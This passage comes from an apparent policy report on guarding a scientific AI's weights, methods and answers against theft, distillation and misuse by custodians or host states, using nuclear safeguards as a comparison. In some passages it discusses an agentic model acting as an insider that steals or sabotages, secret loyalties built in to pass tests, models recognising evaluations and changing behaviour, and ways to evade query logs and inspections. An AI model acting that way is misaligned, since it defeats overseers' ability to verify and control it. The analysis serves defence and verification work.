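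Running a stolen model is also getting cheaper. Hardware costs have been falling by about 30 percent a year, so the cost of running the same model would halve roughly every two years. The cost of answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell much faster, by more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But much of that fall came from smaller models catching up with larger ones, which does not make a particular stolen model cheaper to run.

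### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear control, and many critics object to this. According to Hatz's review, the critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

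Mauricio Baker, by contrast, is cautiously optimistic about verification. In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, which Hatz covers, Baker argues that checking rules on large-scale AI development could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, provided that governments prepare well in advance. The argument relies on chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for focusing on them: large computing sites are detectable, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and computation comes in countable units. Ansari does not claim the same for data, algorithms or trained models, and finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

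The optimists and the critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. The optimists are mostly talking about chips, which are scarce, physical and countable, like fissile material. The critics are right about a model's weights and answers, which have none of these properties. Inspectors who could account for every advanced chip in a country would know how much computing it could do, but not whether one of its laboratories was running a stolen model.

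Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that a nuclear precedent can supply concepts or show that a policy will not work for AI, even where the technologies differ. For example, the balance equation is useless for weights, so a policy that relies on it will not work for AI. The distinction between theft and diversion does carry over, because it depends on what right the adversary has to the guarded thing, whether that is a metal or a file.

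### Six adversaries

The table sorts the people and governments who might misuse a scientific AI by the nuclear regime that their case most resembles.

| Adversary | Closest nuclear regime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal outsider | Physical protection | Has no right to the model and must break in, as the raiders at Pelindaba did |
| Insider | Physical protection | May work with the model but has no right to take a copy, like Smirnov with the uranium at Luch |
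| Foreign state | Physical protection, up to the limit of the design basis threat | Steals what someone else holds, but with a government's budget |
| Authorised user | Safeguards, in part | Puts answers received lawfully to a forbidden use, but is a customer and not a state |
| The custodian's own leadership | Safeguards, in part | Holds the model lawfully and can order its misuse, but has a government above it |
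| Host state | Safeguards | Makes the law and commands the police, so it can take over the model and its guards, as Iraq could at Tuwaitha |

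## Theft of models, methods and answers

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he was not authorized to enter the room or join meetings there, but security cameras showed him near the room on several dates.

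Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Much about the case is unclear. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that in October prosecutors had not said why he might have wanted the recordings. They did say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. His lawyers replied that he had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return, and that he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

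On 24 November a judge granted him bail and remarked, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody. They now allege that investigators found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content (Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026)). Public accounts of the basic chronology are confused. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes footage of Alfozan planting a device on 5 October, five days after staff had found the device described in the release.

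The asset at risk was the conversation in the room, and no public allegation in the case concerns model weights. The room's users discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, so a listener could have learned how OpenAI trains its models and what it would do next. As with Khan's centrifuge knowledge, nothing would be missing afterwards. Limits on copying files from the company's servers would not have helped either, because people were saying the valuable information aloud.

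### RAND's five attackers

Companies and governments mostly discuss such threats in terms introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The report describes five classes of attacker, based on the effort they can put into one operation, and a security level to match each.

| Level | Attacker | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
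| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional taking an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institution on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable institutions on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

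A company at Security Level 3 can probably stop attackers up to the third row. One at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop the attackers in the last row, which is a weaker claim. The same government can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the model, so a custodian has to judge how much its model is worth to a foreign state as well as which states are hostile.

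RAND's list of threats, which Nevo reprints in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes beyond hacking to include bribery, extortion, tampering by suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND's scheme is least convincing where it groups insiders with crime syndicates, because an insider needs hardly any budget. Smirnov stole uranium at Luch alone and without money, and a trusted engineer working for a foreign intelligence service may have both the access of an insider in the third row and the backing of an attacker in the fifth.

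### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top level into a draft specification. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The specification is meant to stop the attacker in the last row of the table, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. It is written mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, because a rival state has the strongest reason to steal or sabotage such a company's models.

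The draft has 43 controls, each adapted from an entry in a US government catalogue of security measures. Eleven concern systems and communications, and nine concern suppliers. The controls protect the most capable models' weights, input data and answers, along with the research and software behind the models.

The models would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where machines run only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The rooms would be shielded against stray radio signals and have no microphones, wireless devices or, if safety codes allow, windows. Two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times. Guards would have to answer an alarm within 15 minutes if protected material is locked away, or 5 if it is not.

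The most distinctive control is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which should hold even if nobody notices the theft. With the exit limited to 100 kilobits per second, the two-terabyte transfer that took four and a half hours in the earlier example would take:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 100,000 bits per second = 160,000,000 seconds, or about five years

The same limited connection could still carry roughly 2,000 words of plain text a second, so researchers would get their answers. The draft leaves each company to set the actual limit. That limit needs a wide margin, because a thief might accept a less precise copy a quarter of the size, which would take about 15 months to extract. The method also fails for small models, whose weights may be no larger than the output people legitimately need.

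Thiergart and colleagues aim to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029, and want companies to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on work that a company cannot hurry:

- **Buildings.** Shielding and secure entrances are much easier to build in than to add.
- **Chips.** Designers have to include security features before manufacture. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host computer's processor for protection, and commercial designs generally do not assume that an attacker can physically tamper with the chip.
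- **Staff.** A company needs time to set up vetting and monitoring, and private vetting may never be good enough without government help.
- **Suppliers.** Somebody has to find out who makes each critical part and inspect samples for tampering.

The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection may exist before the buildings meant to protect them are ready.

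The standard would only partly suit a scientific AI. The custodian could keep the weights in an enclave, but outside scientists could not send questions to a network with no external connections. The custodian would have to bring the scientists inside, carry answers out under control, or accept a lower level of protection for the version that serves the public.

Data tampering is a harder problem. In arguing that its Predictor is safe, LawZero assumes that nobody has corrupted the training data. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to isolate and screen all outside data, but concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A thief who failed to steal the weights might still insert bad data, and limiting the rate of outgoing traffic would not prevent this.

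### Compared with a design basis threat

The standard's description of its attacker serves the same purpose as a design basis threat. But a state writes a design basis threat, usually in secret, and its regulator can make it binding through the operator's licence. The SL5 Task Force published its description, and no company has to adopt it. The standard's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, so some of the people who would have to pay for the defences helped to shape the requirements. That is a conflict of interest, though the standard does not assume a weak attacker.

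The two differ most in how they treat foreign states. A nuclear operator can rely on its government to deal with a foreign army, and the government decides how much foreign espionage the operator must withstand. The SL5 draft treats the most capable foreign intelligence services as the main threat. This makes sense because a company's computers are exposed to those services every day, whereas few plants will ever face a hostile army. But it also means that a private company must hold off an attacker with a budget of $1 billion, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the company may need government intelligence, clearances or equipment to do so.

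Checking compliance is the weakest part of the draft. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that its secure rooms meet the standard. Y-12's high ratings also relied partly on contractors' self-assessments in the period before three protesters reached the uranium store. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. Nevo proposes a better test. US military and intelligence agencies would attack the most important AI systems every three months, using hacking, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials, and companies would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

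### Where companies stand

Public evidence about AI companies' security consists mainly of promises, because companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses. In 2025, Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. On Nevo's reading, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

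Anthropic's policy went further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its promise to be highly protected against most attempts at theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The promise also covers state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques, but leaves determined theft by a state to a later, stricter standard. This level of protection corresponds roughly to the third row of RAND's table. The paper criticises the policy for setting no measurable target for containment, without which outsiders cannot tell whether the company has complied.

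These commitments may have changed since, but the gap in protection against the strongest attackers has not obviously closed. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, still called protecting weights from such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. The SL5 draft's target date also implies that the gap remains.

Nevo doubts that competition will close the gap. A company that loses its model bears only part of the harm, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The Atomic Energy Commission mistakenly relied on a financial incentive at Apollo, where it trusted a company to guard bomb material because the company had to pay for what it lost. Nevo proposes, among other measures, secure data centres owned by the US government, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He would start with small pilot sites that can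 run models but not train them. Such a site might suit a scientific AI, since its custodian has to protect the finished weights for much longer than the training run lasts.

### Methods are harder to contain than weights

RAND has extended its scheme to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge can escape and defines five further security levels for it. These levels add to the protection of weights, since someone who has a model's weights can infer some of the methods behind it.

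Stolen methods can greatly reduce the computing a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind who learned all the intervening methods would need only an eighth of the computing for the same result. Much of that progress was public, so a theft from one company would usually save less.

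A method may also fit on two pages. At the hypothetical limit of 100 kilobits per second, a 1,000-word description would leave the enclave in about half a second, and an employee could take it out without using a computer. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting staff or exploiting careless habits, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many leaks happen without a spy, when researchers give away secrets at conferences or in casual conversation.

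The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to part of the knowledge. Need-to-know rules should have limited Khan in this way. Suppose 200 employees know a four-part method, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking what they know in a given year. The chance that the whole method leaks that year is about 18 percent. If 195 of them know only one part each and five know all four, the chance that one person leaks the whole method falls to about 0.5 percent. The chance that somebody leaks something is still about 18 percent, but the leak will usually contain only one part.

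The five people who know everything still have to meet, and an executive conference room is an obvious place. Compartmentalising information therefore makes a few people and rooms much more valuable to an eavesdropper. Regularly searching those rooms, keeping electronics out and checking who enters would be cheap compared with an SL5 data centre.

Secrecy also slows research, because people in separate compartments cannot correct or build on one another's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers could reach the first two levels quickly. The third adds formal classification of data, separated networks and a programme to detect insiders. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect protecting secrets to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, and they do not tell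 companies which level to choose. LawZero has deliberately published its theory, so the custodian of a scientific AI would do better to concentrate on protecting a few engineering details and any method that makes dangerous abilities easier to obtain.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A customer can copy some of what a model can do without breaking in, by training another model to imitate its answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but it becomes a form of theft when a customer does it at scale against the owner's rules.

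In its February 2026 report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. These are the companies' own figures, and only they can see the logs. The number of prompts or exchanges also does not show how much ability the imitators gained.

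By Anthropic's numbers, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily match. A limit per account would therefore have caught little, so the company had to look for patterns across accounts. Inspectors at Rokkasho face a similar problem, because small losses may each pass as ordinary error and become visible only when added together.

A scientific AI with a small, verified user base would be easier to defend. If the custodian admitted 5,000 scientists, each vouched for by an institution, a distiller would need every one of them to ask 3,200 questions to reach 16 million. The custodian could also reveal less in each answer by giving only a probability. A probability rounded to a whole percent has 101 possible values, while a 500-word explanation shows an imitator how the model connects its evidence. But scientists want the explanations, and withholding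 them would defeat much of the purpose of a Scientist AI. A sensible compromise would be to give full explanations to known users and bare probabilities to everyone else.

The copy would probably be worse than the original, especially on questions unlike those the distiller asked. It would also lack the original's guardrail, because the guardrail is part of the program around the model. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's answers among the assets to protect for this reason, but their closed network avoids the problem mainly because it has no outside customers.

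### Authorised users who want dangerous answers

Some users want one answer from the model, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, rather than the model itself. They may have a valid account and a respectable employer. Locks and encryption do not address this threat, because the custodian is the one giving them the answer.

The guardrail in the Scientist AI design withholds an answer that would raise the odds of harm too far. If it evaluates each answer separately, small increases can accumulate. With the threshold of 2.3 used earlier, an answer that raises the logarithm of the odds by 1 would pass. Five such answers, if their effects add up, would raise the logarithm by 5, multiplying the odds by almost 150. The custodian can address this by comparing the odds after each new answer with what they would have been if the user had received no answers. That requires a record for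 each user, and people who share answers outside the system can still defeat it.

Monitoring users is difficult because dangerous questions are rare and scientists working on vaccines may ask similar ones. Suppose the system has 100,000 users, ten of whom mean harm, and a detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, or about 1,000 honest users. Automatically closing every flagged account would punish more than a hundred honest people for each dangerous one, so trained staff would have to review the cases. They would be tempted to dismiss flags, like the guards at Y-12, who had learned that alarms were usually false.

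Verifying users before giving them access makes that work easier. The custodian can require a named person, a stated purpose and an institution that accepts responsibility, and then reserve the most sensitive subjects for people who already work on them under supervision. This excludes capable scientists without the right employer and gives the custodian considerable power over who may do research. The alternative, a single threshold for everyone, must either block legitimate work on diseases or let some dangerous answers through.

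### When the attacker has AI

RAND's table assumes that more capable attacks need more people and money. AI weakens that link, and Nevo expects it to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Suppose a model could break into a hardened company network without human help, at $200 per attempt. An amateur in RAND's first row, with up to $1,000, could pay for up to five attempts. A custodian that had planned for a syndicate of ten experts might face one person who is equally capable with AI.

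Such a model might still fail against an actively defended network. In the terms Sandia's engineers use for nuclear sites, it might get through the barriers but be interrupted by an alert response team. The developer could also train the model to refuse such work, but anyone who stole the weights could remove that restriction and use the model for the next theft.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. But Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because defenders have to test and approve each change, while an attacker can try a new tool immediately.

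This strengthens the case for defences that do not depend on outwitting the intruder. A network with no outside connection and a physical limit on outgoing data constrain a brilliant attacker almost as much as a mediocre one, although neither stops an attacker from bribing an employee. An agentic model can also be an insider, because it may have access to the company's systems and a goal that theft or sabotage would serve. This applies less to a non-agentic model, which has no goals of its own.

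## Misuse by the AI's custodian or its host state

A scientific AI is diverted when the people who lawfully hold it, or the government above them, use it for a forbidden purpose. A company's leaders might ask it how to break into a competitor's network. A government might take it over to design a biological weapon or to work out which opponents to arrest. Shielded walls and armed guards will not stop a chief executive who tells the staff inside to weaken the guardrail, because the staff would be following orders, like the Iraqi technicians at Tuwaitha.

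Guarding against misuse first requires deciding which uses are forbidden. The NPT does this for plutonium in most countries, but no comparable treaty does it for AI. The limits on an AI's use come from national law, the company's own policy and its contracts with customers. A host state can change the law and put heavy pressure on the company to change its policy and contracts.

### How few people a coup would need

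In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the gravest form of diversion, a coup carried out with AI. Seizing a country has so far required soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. The three researchers expect AI that surpasses people at most work to weaken this check in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military systems that would pass the army's tests and act on it later. A few senior people could also keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

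Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI-assisted coup will happen soon. Armies still consist mostly of people, so anyone who used a model to plan a coup would still need people to carry it out. Competing companies often have models of similar strength, which makes exclusive access hard to keep, although a government could end the competition by taking over the leading projects. Courts, elections and a free press have also survived ambitious leaders with large and loyal staffs, which is reassuring in a stable democracy but much less so where the leader already controls the courts. Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so there are no cases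 to test either view against.

Only exclusive access applies directly to a scientific AI. A system without goals cannot be loyal to anyone, although its custodian could build a loyal agent around it. But leaders with sole access to the world's best predictor might ask it which generals would join them and which judges would rule against them, and they would get honest probabilities.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. More copies of the weights would raise the risk of theft, but letting the groups query one well-guarded copy would avoid much of that added risk.

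### Records in the suspect's hands

Most of the evidence about how a company uses its AI is on the company's own computers. The company also owns the cameras in its secure rooms, and its guards would let the chief executive in. Johnston and Maerli described the same weakness in a nuclear plant when its owner is the suspect.

The obvious record to inspect is the log of questions put to the AI. Every night, the custodian could send an outside body a fingerprint of the log, which is a short code computed from its contents. Inspectors could then detect any later edit, because the edited log would no longer match the code. But the leaders could keep forbidden questions out of the log from the start, or run a second copy of the model on machines that have no log.

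Suppose a complete log holds 10 million questions, 1,000 of which served a forbidden purpose. An inspector who read 30,000 randomly chosen questions, or 0.3 percent of the log, would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 1,000. If the custodian had left those 1,000 out of the log, the inspector would not find any of them even by reading all the rest.

The inspector could also compare the log with the time the computers spent running. If each answer takes one chip one minute, 10 million answers take about 167,000 chip-hours, and the 1,000 answers missing from the log would add only 17, or 0.01 percent. The error in such a comparison would probably be much larger, so the custodian could hide misuse in it, as a state might hide a diversion in the material unaccounted for at Rokkasho. A better remedy is a recording device between the model and its users that the custodian cannot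 alter or bypass without leaving evidence.

Employees can supply evidence that the custodian's records leave out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Defectors exposed much of Iraq's programme. Such evidence may be harder to get from an AI company, which can be small and whose leaders may need only a few trusted people to misuse the model.

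### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government accused each other of wanting too much control over the company's Claude models. The main account of the facts is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). U.S. defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

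Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

- 24 February 2026: Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he will designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
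- 27 February: President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation and bans military contractors from doing any business with the company.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws, which the company has to challenge in two different courts.
- 8 April: The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend one of the designations while it considers the case.
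- 27 August: Judge Rita Lin, in California, rules against the other designation.
- 25 September: The appeals court upholds the designation before it by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Lin found that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

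In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. He also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin had found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC was dissatisfied with Anthropic's fix.

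The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may "manipulate" it. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, analyses the appeals court's ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to require no bad motive, so it judged Anthropic's conduct regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She objected that a contractor would now count as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable.

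The wording may explain why the courts disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why one found retaliation and the other a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, noting that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

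### Two readings of the dispute

On one reading, Anthropic was a custodian resisting its host state. The two uses it refused, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, are among those that would most help a small group hold power. Autonomous weapons do not disobey as soldiers might, and mass surveillance can find opponents. Hegseth's threats support this reading because they were inconsistent. Lin observed that the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The government also kept working with the company on its newer Mythos model.

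On the other reading, the state had reason to be wary of a supplier that decides how its models behave. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government in the appeal, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". In a democracy, elected leaders answer for how the army fights, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive.

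Michael went further in his memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government produced no evidence for this. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude's behaviour there, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

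The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. This is more plausible in principle, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. It also resembles the secret loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear. But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer relied mainly on trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

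A government that distrusts a supplier can buy from another, and Anthropic did not dispute this. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Switching would have addressed the Pentagon's worry about relying on Claude, so that worry alone does not explain a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and every military contractor.

Even if Anthropic had won its two assurances, it could not have checked compliance, because they were purely contractual and the company cannot see the questions the Pentagon puts to Claude. A custodian that handed a scientific AI to its government on similar terms would be like a nuclear inspectorate with a signed agreement but no inspectors. If the appeals ruling stands, a custodian that openly sets a strict guardrail for government users could also lose its government business.

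### Who checks the company

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei and senior figures from Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an independent outside auditor, and give oversight to an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

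METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

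A third approach would put government evaluators inside the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes one such proposal, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. The act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

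| | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | A non-profit evaluator | Government evaluators |
| What they see | Whether the company's own controls work | Internal data on the pace of research; the public gets a redacted version | The company's models and work from the inside |
| Who pays | Probably the company, as with a financial audit | Probably METR's donors, since its past practice was to take no fee from AI companies for evaluations | Probably taxpayers |
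| After a bad finding | The board committee should make sure that the company fixes the problem; there is no legal penalty | METR can publish its view but cannot compel the company to act | The regulator could block a dangerous model |

The accord's board committee could be useful against a chief executive because it can demand answers that an employee can't, but its independence depends on who appoints the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the shareholder votes. An auditor the company hires and pays also has a financial reason not to offend it.

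An outsider with access can contradict a company, as METR showed when its assessment of 5 November said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said that it was relying on expectations about future models, not on observations of current ones. However, METR was measuring the pace of research, and it would have needed different records to look for misuse by Anthropic's leaders.

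Government evaluators would be well placed to catch misuse by a chief executive but badly placed to catch misuse by the government that employs them. In a dispute like the one over Claude, they could also give the host state more information about a company it was trying to pressure. They would be safer if they answered to a court or to Congress as well as to the executive branch.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates several existing arrangements by criteria from political theory. Voluntary commitments by AI companies fail on accountability because no outside body can demand an explanation or impose a penalty. Britain's AI Security Institute does better on accountability but fails on the power to correct, because companies can refuse it access and it cannot block a release. These are one analyst's judgments, and they predate the White House accord, which adds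 an outside auditor but gives nobody outside the company the power to impose a penalty.

### Checks between governments

A host state that misuses an AI will not report itself, so only another government or an international body can check it. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They assume strong political will on both sides and well-resourced attempts to cheat.

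Under Scher and Thiergart's simplest proposal, each state would declare its data centres and admit foreign inspectors, who would count the AI chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. This needs no new technology. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can work together as one. Chips could also be located by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. But a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from somewhere else.

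The inspectors would then check what the chips had been doing. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify the use of 7 million, 200,000 remain unexplained:

7,200,000 available − 7,000,000 verified = 200,000 unverified

A forbidden training run that needs 1 million chip-hours could not have taken place there that month, although five such months would leave enough chip-hours for one. This balance works better than counting copies of the weights, because nobody can copy a chip-hour. Inspectors could verify the declared work by rerunning samples of it on computers that both sides trust.

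Verifying chip-hours is a much weaker check on how a government uses a finished model than on training. If each answer takes one chip one minute, the 200,000 unverified chip-hours would be enough for 12 million answers. That gap is tolerable in a treaty that limits training but too large for one that forbids weapons research with a scientific AI.

For finished models, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre under strong security and close monitoring. If a model existed in only two or three declared places, foreign inspectors would have few doors and cables to watch. The SL5 standard's physical limit on outgoing data, which slows theft, could also help inspectors because they could test it without seeing the weights. They would still have to trust that no copy had left before they arrived, just as inspectors in Iran cannot confirm the present uranium stock from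 an old count.

Technology could replace some of this access, but most of that technology is not ready. One proposal would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to check the chip's work against the declaration. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. Ansari reports an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

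These devices would be in the hands of the state they were meant to check. Ansari argues that they need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as it does with IAEA seals. A government with a specialised laboratory could defeat a single chip, but defeating thousands one by one would be impractical. The greater danger is a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing, since it would be in every chip.

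Cheats could also split a training run into much smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, could in theory be split into 58. Software that detects training runs has reached 95 percent accuracy on ordinary workloads, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise theirs.

### An IAEA for AI?

Many people propose the IAEA as the model for AI inspections. Rost thinks they risk copying the institution without what makes it work, which is that its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the scientists they inspect. An AI evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. Rost cites a study in which models recognised tests with up to 80 percent accuracy.

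Rost also doubts the IAEA's power to correct what it finds, partly because a state can leave the NPT on 90 days' notice. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would have the same weakness even if it solved the measurement problem.

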